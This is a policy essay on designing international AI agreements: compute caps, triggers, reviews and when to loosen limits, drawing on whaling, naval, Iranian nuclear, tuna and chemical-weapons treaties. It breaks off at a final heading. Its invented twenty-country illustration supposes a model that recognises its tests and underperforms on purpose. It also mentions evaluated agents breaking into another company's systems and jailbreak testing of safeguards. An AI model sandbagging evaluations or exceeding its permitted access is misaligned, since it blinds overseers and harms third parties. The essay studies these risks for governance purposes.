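Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a conditional treaty that would trigger intervention when auditors found a problem. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, including audits of the models and of the developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

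This design uses compute, which is easy to measure, to decide which models deserve attention, and leaves the harder judgment about danger to experts. Its weakness is that the experts would have to declare a danger, possibly in a model from their own country's leading company. If training continues while the auditors work, disagreement within the network would leave a dangerous project running. Requiring training to wait for approval would shift the burden of delay from the public to the developer.

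Incidents could also serve as triggers. A 2026 framework for escalating AI incidents uses eight criteria and applies them to ten test incidents. With that many criteria, the rule for combining them matters as much as their wording. Suppose officials correctly recognise each criterion 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If a serious incident has to meet all eight, they will catch it only 43 percent of the time. If any one is enough, and officials wrongly tick each criterion for 5 percent of harmless incidents, about a third of harmless incidents will cause false alarms. Ten cases are also too few to estimate error rates well, since a method that classified all ten correctly could still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

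*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes restricting AI development immediately rather than waiting for a trigger that might come too late. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor smaller training runs down to 10²² FLOP. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer and track AI chips to check compliance.

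Whether restricting AI development now is better than a conditional treaty depends on how likely a trigger is to fire in time. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI development becomes catastrophic without restrictions, and that restrictions would prevent the catastrophe and do the same harm whether they begin now or later. If a trigger would fire in time in 90 percent of the dangerous cases, restricting now does less harm on average only if a catastrophe would be more than 41 times as harmful as the restrictions. If the trigger would work only half the time, the figure falls to 9. People who think a catastrophe could kill everyone will put the ratio far above either number and want to restrict now, even if the trigger is quite reliable.

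Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that further advances in AI could make it less effective. An immediate ban also lacks the main attraction of an if-then commitment, because governments that doubt the danger would have to bear its full burden from the first day. These are the governments a conditional treaty is most likely to bring in.

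## When should obligations loosen, and on what evidence?

An AI agreement will probably need a way to loosen its limits, because few governments will accept a strict rule that can only become stricter. Governments choosing a limit under uncertainty may also make it tighter than the danger requires, and its burden then grows every year. Koremenos's work on limited durations suggests that states commit more readily when they know they can leave later.

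But allowing limits to loosen when a condition is met also gives companies that would profit a reason to lobby the officials who judge the condition, pay for studies that appear to satisfy it, and stockpile equipment for when the rule ends. Opponents of any loosening can obstruct it just as hard, as they did for decades over whaling.

### The whaling formula that nobody used

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* kept the ban "under review, based upon the best scientific advice" and committed the commission to a comprehensive assessment of the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990.

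Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) disagreed about how many whales they could safely catch and whether anyone should hunt whales at all. Scientists could help only with the first disagreement. According to *The 'moratorium'*, the IWC's history of the whaling ban, its scientific committee spent more than eight years developing a formula that would set safe catches even from poor data. The commission endorsed the formula in 1994. But according to an IWC press release that year, members would not consider catches above zero until they had also settled other issues, including a system of inspectors and observers.

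They spent the next 12 years on those issues, arguing over how to track ships, whether to keep DNA records of dead whales and who would pay. In 2004 the chair proposed a compromise that would have ended the ban on a fixed date and limited whaling to national waters for about the first five years. Some governments objected to linking the inspection rules to the end of the ban, although the commission had made those rules a condition for ending it. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which needed three-quarters of the votes and got 23 of 52. A year later the commission's working group declared an impasse.

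Lifting the ban took a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the voters could keep it indefinitely. A government that opposed whaling on principle had little reason to finish the inspection rules, because that would remove an argument for the ban. The commission never used the formula to set a commercial catch, whereas formulas now raise and lower quotas for some tuna.

In September 2018, members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) defeated another Japanese plan, this one to create a committee to set commercial quotas, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Japan announced its withdrawal that December. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's statement, *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (2018), complained that Japan had engaged in dialogue for over 30 years. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and said it would whale only in its own waters, stop hunting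 in the Antarctic, and keep to limits calculated by the commission's method, as Dawn's *Japan leaves IWC to restart commercial whale hunts* reported.

Japan's whaling since it left the commission is close to what the first stage of the 2004 compromise would have allowed, but without the commission's inspection rules. Opponents of whaling still gained something, because Japan ended its Antarctic hunt. A similar exit from an AI agreement would be much riskier, because a country that left and built a dangerous model could harm everyone.

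### Battleship limits and a country outside the treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Article XXI (text hosted by San Diego State University) required the parties to hold a conference after eight years to consider changes in light of "possible technical and scientific developments". Any party could ask for a conference sooner if changed circumstances affected its security. In both cases the limits stayed the same unless the parties agreed to change them. But any party could end the whole treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to end it on the first possible date.

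Two later treaties contained "escalator clauses", which let parties exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built too much. The London treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, Japan and the United States. Article 21 (in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) let a party that felt threatened by an outsider's shipbuilding announce an increase in its own fleet, and the other two could then increase theirs proportionately. Nobody had to approve the increase or check the reasons for it.

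The clause did little damage when Britain used it to keep five cruisers in 1936. Japan responded by keeping one (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*), which displaced 3,120 tons, about 3 percent of Japan's allowance for its class.

The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936, which lowered the maximum size of a battleship's guns from 16 inches to 14. Under Article 4 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*), the limit would return to 16 inches unless all five Washington powers accepted 14 by 1 April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), the record of the British Parliament. The United States asked all the powers again in June (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*), and the Otago Daily Times' *GUN CALIBRES* (1937) reported that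 Japan had decided to refuse again. Japan's refusal returned the limit to 16 inches for the treaty's signatories, although Japan was not one of them.

| | Largest gun | Largest battleship |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
| Second London treaty, as signed in 1936 | 14 inches | 35,000 tons |
| After Japan's refusal, April 1937 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
| After the escalator clause, June 1938 | 16 inches | 45,000 tons |
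| Japan's *Yamato*, begun in November 1937 | 18.1 inches | About 64,000 tons |

Raising the tonnage limit required evidence. Under Article 25, a party could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them, but it first had to give notice and consult the other parties for three months. In February 1938 Japan refused to tell Britain, France and the United States what it was building (Hansard, 1938). On 8 March the US Secretary of State admitted to the US chargé in the United Kingdom that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but he wanted to use the clause anyway (Hull, 1938).

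In a later telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed treating Japan's silence as the evidence. Under the draft wording, the governments had "no alternative" but to accept reports that Japan was building oversized ships, because it would not answer. The three governments published their formal notes on 1 April, and on 30 June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938) records that Britain had wanted a lower figure and planned to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. The United States had wanted no upper limit.

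The reports were right. Japan had begun building *Yamato* the previous November, and the ship was far larger than even the new limit allowed. A clause that required proof might have held the other navies to 35,000 tons for years. But a clause that didn't require proof would also let any party that wanted to escape a limit use a secretive outsider as an excuse. The three months of consultation helped contain that risk, because the parties ended up with a higher limit instead of none.

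The naval limits loosened while the danger was growing, because they no longer protected the countries that obeyed them. Anthropic's exceptions for when competitors act recklessly rest on similar reasoning. A drafter should write a separate clause for loosening in response to outsiders, since evidence about what they are building does not show whether the technology has become safer.

### Why Iran could qualify by waiting

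The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed some sanctions to end either on evidence of peaceful use or after a set time. According to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*, the EU was to lift its remaining proliferation-related sanctions on "Transition Day", which would come eight years after the deal took effect or when international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came first.

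Germany, France and Britain said in a joint statement that by September 2023 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 18 times the permitted amount (German Foreign Office's *JCPoA*, 2023). Most of the remaining UN restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme still expired on 18 October, as Caves and Lincy report in *A Necessary Transition to Sanctions Convergence*.

The European sanctions stayed because European governments had to act to lift them and chose not to. Britain also copied the expiring UN listings of people and organisations into its own sanctions law. The British foreign ministry's *UK Statement on Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day* (2023) counts 84 of these, as well as 112 British listings that were due to end. The three governments said their decision complied with the deal and offered to reverse it if Iran returned to its commitments. The UN sanctions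 came back two years later.

If the negotiators had required both eight years and a clean finding from the inspectors, the UN restrictions would have continued automatically. But the inspectors might never have reached such a broad finding, and Iran might not have signed a deal that depended on it. A less demanding rule would have loosened the restrictions on the eighth anniversary only if Iran was within its uranium limit that day. Inspectors can check a stockpile much more easily than they can show that a country has no hidden programme.

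### Finke's conditions for an AI agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) asks how an agreement that caps training compute should end. Finke surveyed the termination clauses of major nuclear, naval, biological-weapons and environmental treaties and found none that sets out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. North Korea and the United States both used such clauses, which cover "extraordinary events", to leave nuclear arms treaties in the early 2000s. The survey does not cover whaling, which may be the closest precedent for imposing a strict limit first and working out later how to lift it.

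Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- Accuracy: whether the condition reflects the real level of risk, even when interested parties try to manipulate it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a state can still get out if its own assessment changes.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition holds.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

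This order of criteria assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fear it less would care more about the last three.

| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
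| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

None of these is both accurate and easy to verify. "Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, so it comes closest to measuring what matters, but it's hard to test. Finke describes a safeguard that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When an open challenge let many more people try, several succeeded within five days. A treaty that loosened its limits after the first result would have relied on a test that was much too weak.

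The parties could instead ask a council of experts, but they would have to choose the question carefully. If the council estimates the overall chance of catastrophe, it may weigh the risks differently from the governments, for instance by caring less about mass unemployment and more about AI systems that escape control. Governments would see that as a loss of sovereignty. Narrower technical questions leave those judgments to governments, but the answers may not be enough to show that development is safe.

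Even an agreement with no relaxation condition could end. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent, and a fundamental change that nobody foresaw can occasionally justify leaving. One such change, which Finke considers likely, is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its obligations. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a large AI data centre has been built. The notice period is meant to let members respond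 before an outsider catches up.

### Where the proposal is weakest

Five years may be too short for Finke's organisation to hire its staff and define safety for a technology that keeps changing. The whaling scientists needed more than eight years to write a catch formula, and they already had a committee and a fairly stable subject.

The default outcome is a bigger problem. Finke does not specify what happens if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension, but an agreement that "should end after 5 years" would presumably lapse. A government that wanted to build without limits could then get its way by rejecting every proposal. The whaling ban gave the same advantage to governments that wanted no loosening. Finke suggests that the consent of only some parties could be enough, which would deal with a lone holdout but not a split between the leading AI powers.

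If a danger is irreversible, it seems safer to keep the limit in place when talks fail. But the parties would then need some protection against endless obstruction. They could agree to settle the full list of conditions for loosening the limit by a set date and add nothing afterward. The whaling commission, by contrast, added conditions after its scientists had finished their work.

A fixed compute cap would also loosen by itself as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then in five years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will match one that takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is above California's threshold. Finke accepts that a cap would not pause progress. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts AI research as well as compute, partly for this reason.

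Developers who expect the cap to end can also prepare by buying chips, building data centres and planning much larger models. Finke notes that this preparation makes a fixed time limit less accurate, and that the expiry date gives lobbyists a single decision to focus on. If the cap rose in several small steps, lobbyists would have less to gain from any one decision, and there would be no single day when every developer could start a much larger training run.

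### What five quiet years would show

Finke includes an absence of AI incidents among the possible conditions and rates its accuracy as medium. That seems generous, because the agreement would prevent developers from building the models that people worry about most, so a lack of incidents would mostly be evidence about weaker models. Similarly, low chloride in the aquifer while the countries pump 70 million cubic metres doesn't show that they could safely pump 100 million.

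Suppose governments think there is a 20 percent chance that models above the cap would be catastrophic. Nobody is allowed to build these models, so the chance of five quiet years under the cap is high either way, at 95 percent if the models would be catastrophic and 99 percent if they would be safe. After five quiet years, the governments should lower their estimate from 20 percent to just over 19 percent.

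Five years without a serious incident are weak evidence, even about the models that remain legal. If serious incidents happen at random at an average rate of 0.6 a year, there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none in five years. Anyone who wants to keep the limits could also sabotage the condition by causing an incident. A condition that counted every incident would probably never be met, because one database that Finke cites lists 370 in 2025 alone, including 211 attributed to malicious actors.

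Governments would learn more from a supervised trial above the limit. The aquifer countries could pump harder from one well and monitor the salt level. An AI agreement could allow one larger model in a secure facility. Suppose such a trial would reveal trouble 60 percent of the time if larger models are dangerous, and produce a false alarm 10 percent of the time if they aren't. A clean result would lower the estimated probability that larger models are dangerous from 20 percent to 10. But the trial carries some of the risk that the agreement exists to prevent. In 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems.

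### Why the loosening threshold should be lower

If obligations tighten and loosen at the same threshold, small measurement errors will repeatedly trigger changes. Suppose the true chloride level in the aquifer stays at 250 milligrams per litre, and storms make the six-monthly readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 20. With a single threshold at 250, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so the countries would change the cap about ten times in ten years.

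The gap between the thresholds has to be clearly larger than the usual measurement error to help much. If the cap tightened above 250 and loosened below 240, it would still change about eight times in ten years. If it loosened only below 200, which is two and a half standard deviations lower, fewer than 1 percent of readings would loosen it by mistake.

The gap between the thresholds for tightening and loosening the cap also has to allow for the effect of the cap itself. Suppose chloride settles at 270 when the countries pump 100 million cubic metres and at 190 when they pump 70 million. If the cap tightened above 250 and loosened below 200, it would keep tightening and loosening, and chloride would keep moving between 270 and 190, even if every reading were perfect. Because the tighter cap lowers chloride by 80, the countries should loosen it only when the reading falls below 170 (250 minus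 80), with a further margin for error.

Deciding when to loosen obligations is harder for AI because its capabilities rarely fall. A model that can break into a computer network this year will still be able to next year, so rules that loosen only when its test score drops may never loosen. But the protection around the model can improve. An agreement could tighten its rules when models gain a dangerous ability and loosen them when attackers can no longer use that ability.

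Suppose the rules tighten if attackers get past a model's safeguards in more than 5 percent of attempts, and loosen once the rate is below 1 percent. Testers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95 percent confident the rate was below 1 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks, but the open challenge shows that this is often untrue.

Some measurements are too uncertain for separate thresholds for tightening and loosening obligations to be of much use. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 covered a twelvefold range. A gap between the thresholds wide enough to allow for that uncertainty would, in practice, keep the rules from ever loosening.

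### Should loosening need stronger evidence?

In the earlier aquifer example, an unnecessary cut in pumping cost $20 million and a missed seepage cost $180 million, so the countries were right to cut when the probability of seepage was above 10 percent. If changing the cap were free, they should restore it once the probability fell below 10 percent, when they would be more than 90 percent sure the aquifer was safe. The standard is high because a miss costs much more than an unnecessary cut, and the same threshold applies whether the countries are lowering the cap or restoring it.

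The standards for tightening and loosening differ when change itself has a cost. If each change to the cap costs $5 million, the countries should tighten it only when the probability of seepage is above 12.5 percent and loosen it only when the probability is below 7.5 percent. If they could not restore the cap in time after a mistaken loosening, and seawater then did $1.8 billion of damage, they should loosen it only when the probability is below about 0.8 percent.

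Loosening a rule should also require better evidence than tightening it, because the evidence comes from the companies that understand a frontier model best, and they usually stand to gain from looser rules. One credible warning might be enough to tighten a rule, while loosening it could require several good results in a row from testers the companies neither choose nor pay.

If the standard for loosening obligations is so high that no evidence could meet it, countries that expected relief will eventually leave, as Japan did, and others will refuse to join. People would also lose any benefits safe models could have brought, including in medicine. The standard should be demanding, but the parties should be able to say before they sign what evidence would meet it.

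### What can governments take back?

Governments could reverse a mistake about battleships. The Washington treaty (San Diego State University text) required the parties to make most of the ships they had agreed to give up unfit for combat within six months and to scrap them within eighteen. The ships were also too big to hide and could not be copied.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no government can be sure of deleting every copy. Publishing a better training method is similarly hard to reverse, since other developers will keep using it even if the original model is withdrawn. Keeping the weights secret mostly delays the spread of a model's capabilities, because downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by little more than half a year on cybersecurity.

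An agreement should first relax the controls it can restore if something goes wrong. These include limits on access to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, on the model's use in a particular industry, and on the use of large groups of chips that inspectors monitor. Allowing larger training runs is riskier, because a thief could copy the resulting weights and the developer will remember what it learned. Permission to release weights for anyone to download should come last.

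Finke envisages raising the compute cap gradually, but even a single step can be large. If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, doubling the cap lets developers advance as far as eight months of those improvements would. Raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP allows more than two years' worth of progress at once. Smaller steps would give testers time to examine each new generation of models before the next increase.

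The parties could also make each increase temporary, so that the old cap returned after a year unless they voted to keep the new one. Returning to the old cap would stop further large training runs, but the models developers had trained in the meantime would still exist.

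## How could scheduled reviews and triggers work together?

Some agreements already combine the two methods. Since 2022, the governments that fish for Atlantic bluefin tuna have used a formula that recalculates their catch limits every three years, and they check for surprises every year. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a review conference every five years and a separate procedure for updating its lists of chemicals at any time. These examples suggest leaving urgent, narrow decisions to triggers and using reviews to keep the triggers accurate.

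### A formula for the bluefin catch

The members of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) used to negotiate each catch limit, and sometimes set it far above the scientific advice. In 2017, scientists advised that the stocks would keep growing only if the annual limits were no higher than 28,000 tonnes for the eastern stock and 1,000 tonnes for the western stock. The members chose 36,000 tonnes by 2020 for the eastern stock and 2,350 tonnes for the western stock, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Backsliding by ICCAT Jeopardizes Future of Atlantic Fisheries* (2017).

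ICCAT (2022) replaced this bargaining with a formula. For each side of the ocean, scientists combine five signs of how many fish there are, such as surveys of larvae and the catch rates of Japanese longline boats. They scale each one so that 1 is its average over a recent stable period, then average all five over three years. If the result is *J*, the formula starts from

$$\text{catch} = \begin{cases} kJ & \text{if } J \geq 1 \\ kJ^2 & \text{if } J < 1 \end{cases}$$

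where *k* is a multiplier that the scientists set in advance. When *J* is above 1, fleets take a fixed share of the fish. Below 1 the share itself shrinks, so at 0.8 the formula gives 0.64*k*. To avoid sudden jumps, the scientists then take the square root of the proportional change. If the old limit was *k*, the ratio of 0.64 becomes 0.8, and the limit falls by 20 percent. The limit can't rise by more than 20 percent or fall by more than 35 percent from one three-year period to the next, and in the first period it could fall by only 10 percent.

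The formula's catch limits for 2026 to 2028 use figures from 2022 to 2024, so a collapse that began in 2025 would not affect the formula's result until 2029. The yearly check is meant to detect such surprises. Under the protocol from ICCAT (2023), scientists look for "exceptional circumstances", such as a reading outside the range that covers 95 percent of their simulations, missing data, or a catch at least 20 percent above the formula's limit.

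An exceptional reading does not automatically change the limit, because the scientists must first judge whether the formula's result is still sound. But if they advise that a declining stock calls for action and the governments can't agree on any, the limit falls by 10 percent the following year. This is a mild version of the reversed default in the Iran deal. The members must also review the formula by 2028 and every six years after that.

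The formula had its first serious test in 2025. A new genetic method, which estimates the number of adult fish from how often samples contain close relatives, suggested that the western stock was healthier than scientists had thought. The scientists could not agree on whether this counted as exceptional, so ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* gave the governments two results, one from the adopted formula and one from a version adjusted for the new evidence.

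| Annual limit, in tonnes | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 |
| Adopted formula's result for 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 2,568 |
| Adjusted formula's result for 2026–2028 | 45,191 | 2,963 |
| Limit that governments chose for 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 3,081.6 |

The governments used the adopted formula in the east, where it gave the higher number, and exceeded both results in the west. ICCAT (2025) announced increases of 19.3 percent in the east and 13 percent in the west. The western limit is exactly 120 percent of the adopted formula's result. Under the protocol, catches could exceed that result by up to 20 percent before scientists had to reconsider, and the governments set the limit at the top of that range. The new western limit is only 4 percent above the adjusted result, so the biological harm may be small. ICCAT (2025) also promises that the limits for 2029 to 2031 will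 follow the formula "strictly", and treats any western catch above 3,081.6 tonnes as exceptional.

Two months later, the United States told ICCAT that it would stop counting its recreational catch, which was 451 tonnes in 2024, against its quota. If every country filled its quota and American anglers caught the same amount as in 2024, the total would be 38 percent above the formula's original result. Canada, the EU and Japan objected, and the EU argued that exceeding the limit would trigger the exceptional-circumstances protocol. ICCAT's secretariat disagreed with the American reading but had no authority to settle the question, according to ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026).

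Even so, the formula gives members a reference number, so everyone can see how far they departed from it. ICCAT has done worse with yellowfin tuna, for which it has no agreed division of the catch. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that fleets have exceeded the catch limit for 12 years and that members again failed to agree on how to divide it in November 2026.

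### How a poisoning changed the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. The lists determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to inspection. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the lists stayed the same from 1997 to 2020, despite published allegations that Soviet scientists had developed a more toxic class of nerve agents called Novichoks. The scientific report for the 2013 review conference mentioned these agents but said there was too little information to comment on them.

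On 4 March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second poisoning with the same agent killed a woman that summer. The Chemical Weapons Convention's fourth review conference met in November, eight months after the attack, and ended without consensus, largely because of disputes over chemical attacks in Syria. The fifth, in May 2023, also failed to reach consensus.

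Countries updated the lists by a different route. Under Article XV, a technical change takes effect if the convention's Executive Council recommends it and no country objects within 90 days. If a country objects, the annual conference of all the parties decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichoks. Russia objected at first but agreed once the others accepted its own proposed additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. On 27 November 2019 the conference approved five families of chemicals, which Chemistry World described as the first additions since the treaty began. They took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

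The amendment probably succeeded because it was narrow. A government could vote to list a nerve agent without admitting that it had used one, whereas at the review conference all the parties had to accept one document covering everything they disagreed about. Kelle calls the amendment a "temporary island of cooperation" and doubts that it resolved the underlying disputes over who was breaking the treaty.

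It was also slow. The new rules took effect 27 months after the attack, because countries needed almost 21 months to decide and the treaty then required another six. No provisional rule applied in the meantime, but the general ban already made using a Novichok illegal, which limited the damage from the delay. An AI agreement would benefit from a similar general duty that covers dangerous abilities nobody has thought to list.

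### Which decisions belong to reviews, and which to triggers?

No AI agreement combines reviews and triggers in this way. Anthropic's risk reports and the EU's Code of Practice mix scheduled and event-driven updates, but they mostly govern what a company must report. A treaty could take parts of its design from the tuna and chemical weapons agreements, and the rest from the record of the other agreements.

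Reviews should set the indicators and thresholds, because both go out of date. Between reviews they should stay fixed, so that no government can redefine a threshold it is about to cross. A similar worry came up in talks on Pacific bluefin tuna, where negotiators temporarily loosened the cap on how fast limits could change. According to minutes from WCPFC, the fisheries commission for the western and central Pacific, an observer from Pew urged members not to allow ad hoc changes in future. As an exception, testers must be able to replace AI test exercises that have leaked or become too easy, as long as the new ones measure the same ability at the same difficulty.

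A trigger should bring in provisional measures immediately, without a vote. The parties therefore have to write those measures in advance, while nobody knows whose model will be affected. ICCAT's 10 percent cut is a precedent, although scientists must first agree that there is a problem.

Triggered measures should lapse unless the next scheduled review confirms them. A government that fears false alarms can accept a much lower threshold for triggering them if its companies would lose months of business from a mistake rather than years. The deadline also makes the parties examine the evidence while it is recent. Without an end date, an emergency rule can stay in force because nobody wants the trouble of reopening it.

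A set number of parties should be able to call an early review, in case a danger appears that no indicator measures, as with the Salisbury poisoning. If a single country could call one, it could keep the others in permanent session, but requiring a majority would leave a worried minority waiting for the next scheduled review. About a quarter of the parties seems reasonable. An early review would start a decision process without changing any obligation, so an unnecessary one would waste little beyond officials' time.

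Parties should loosen restrictions only at reviews, whether scheduled or early, and only below a separate, lower threshold, because apparent improvements need checking. The southern bluefin tuna commission (CCSBT) reports that in 2026 its scientific advisers treated an unusually high catch rate as an exceptional circumstance. ICCAT's protocol is less strict than the rule proposed here, because its scientists can also consider raising a limit between scheduled calculations.

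### An illustration with twenty countries

The following agreement is invented, and its numbers are only for illustration. Twenty countries, including all those with leading AI developers, sign a treaty that takes effect on 1 January 2028.

Independent testers ask each frontier model to take control of 50 mock power-company networks, which are hard enough that the best models initially manage two or three. They test on the first day of January, April, July and October, and need 14 days to check the results. If a model takes control of at least 10 networks, its developer has 14 days to withdraw it from everyone except approved security researchers and to stop training a more capable successor.

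The countries hold a review every 1 March, starting in 2029. The restrictions end at the next scheduled review unless 14 of the 20 countries vote to keep them. Votes to keep or end existing restrictions take effect immediately, and new rules take effect after 60 days. Any five countries can call an early review, which must take place within 30 days.

Suppose that a model gains the dangerous ability on 10 April 2029, nine days after a test. Testers find it on 1 July, in the next test, and confirm the result on 15 July, and the restrictions apply from 29 July. The lag is 110 days, 82 of them before the test. With yearly reviews alone, the countries would consider the model on 1 March 2030, and new rules would apply on 30 April, after 385 days. If the length of task AI can complete still doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 2-fold in 110 days and 11-fold in 385. Monthly tests would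 reduce the trigger's lag to 49 days. A test before every release would also keep the model from reaching the public in the meantime.

Now suppose that the model tested on 1 July 2029 is much weaker, but gains control of 11 networks because the passwords to several of them have leaked onto the internet. The restrictions again begin on 29 July. The developer complains, the testers run 50 fresh exercises, and on 20 August they report that the model succeeded in only 7. Five countries call an early review the next day. The review meeting on 20 September ends the restrictions after 53 days. Without the early-review clause, they would have lasted until 1 March, or 215 days.

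Bad luck could produce the same false alarm without any leak. A model that can take control of 16 percent of such networks has about a 27 percent chance of reaching a threshold of 10 out of 50. With 200 networks and a threshold of 40, the chance falls to about 8 percent, so it is worth spending much more on larger tests.

In a third version, no model comes close to the threshold for more than two years. Then, on 1 June 2030, a new model begins to recognise the mock networks and perform badly on purpose. That August, criminals use it to break into real power companies. On 1 September, five countries call an early review. The review meets on 1 October, replaces the test and votes to restrict the model. The restrictions apply from 30 November, 182 days after 1 June. If the countries had waited for the scheduled review, the lag would have been 333 days. With only the trigger, the low scores would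 have kept the model legal until someone rewrote the test.

Even if nothing had gone wrong during those quiet years, the reviews would have given the countries a reason to compare test scores with real attacks and a regular chance to loosen rules that were stricter than necessary.

| | Combined design | Yearly reviews only | Trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast crossing: days until restrictions apply | 110 | 385 | 110 |
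| False alarm: days of unnecessary restriction | 53 | None, because the retest comes before the review | No limit |
| Quiet period with a failing test: days until restrictions apply | 182 | 333 | No limit |

These figures are based on the assumptions that developers obey, that testers can see models before release, and that 14 governments can agree at a single meeting, which may be the least realistic of the three.

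### Where the combination could fail

Governments have to agree on more under the combined design. Besides review dates, they need to settle an indicator, a threshold, a set of provisional measures and two voting rules. The Doha talks showed how hard it can be to settle even one threshold.

ICCAT made the problem more manageable by first agreeing on its aims, such as keeping the chance of either stock falling to a dangerously low level to no more than 15 percent. Scientists then simulated each candidate formula over 30 years, 48 times in each of 48 models of the fishery. The governments then compared the results of whole formulas, which is easier than negotiating one number at a time.

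This approach doesn't always work, and it takes time. Governments needed ten years of research and mediation to adopt a similar plan for Pacific bluefin in September 2026, according to De Augustinis (2026), *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to*. At the same meeting, they failed to agree on a framework that would have triggered restrictions for three other tuna species. Negotiators of an AI treaty have far less data for simulations than the tuna scientists, who had decades of it. They would probably do better to start with one or two indicators and add others at later reviews, rather than delay the treaty until they have a full set.

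More seriously, opponents could use the review to undo the restrictions that the trigger imposed. In the illustration, seven countries could refuse to confirm the restrictions on 1 March 2030, and the developer could release its model that afternoon. The next test would restore the restrictions on 29 April, but by then the weights could be on thousands of computers.

The treaty can close this gap by requiring a fresh test shortly before each review. If the model still scores above the threshold, a new period of restrictions starts as soon as the old one ends, whatever the vote. Opponents would have to persuade the other countries to change the threshold. If the new score is below the threshold, the restrictions end unless 14 countries vote to keep them for another reason. The lapse would then protect developers from false alarms without letting a minority of countries end restrictions on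 a model that still scores above the threshold.

However, the United States and China might refuse to join any treaty in which other countries could outvote them. If each insisted on a veto over changes to the threshold, the design would still work if the original threshold was good, but members might never be able to correct a bad one. And no voting rule can stop a powerful country from reinterpreting its obligations, as the United States did with its recreational tuna catch.

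Governments might also treat the trigger as a reason to do nothing until it fires. A developer whose model takes over 9 of the 50 networks has followed the rules, and its government may see no need for further precautions. ICCAT's members treated their 20 percent tolerance similarly. The treaty should therefore impose some duties from the first day, such as protecting model weights from theft, and add others at levels well below the main threshold.

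Finally, complicated procedures can make inaction look like progress. While the danger grows, a government can truthfully say that experts are examining an indicator, a protocol is under discussion and a review is due next year. In its 2025 text, ICCAT acknowledged that the formula's limit applied to the western stock, then set a higher limit.

Delays would be harder to hide if the treaty's secretariat published, for each alarm, when the test took place, when the result came in and when the restrictions began. It could also publish how each country voted at the review. Anyone could then see, for example, that restrictions had begun 90 days after the test instead of the agreed 28.

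### The case for something simpler

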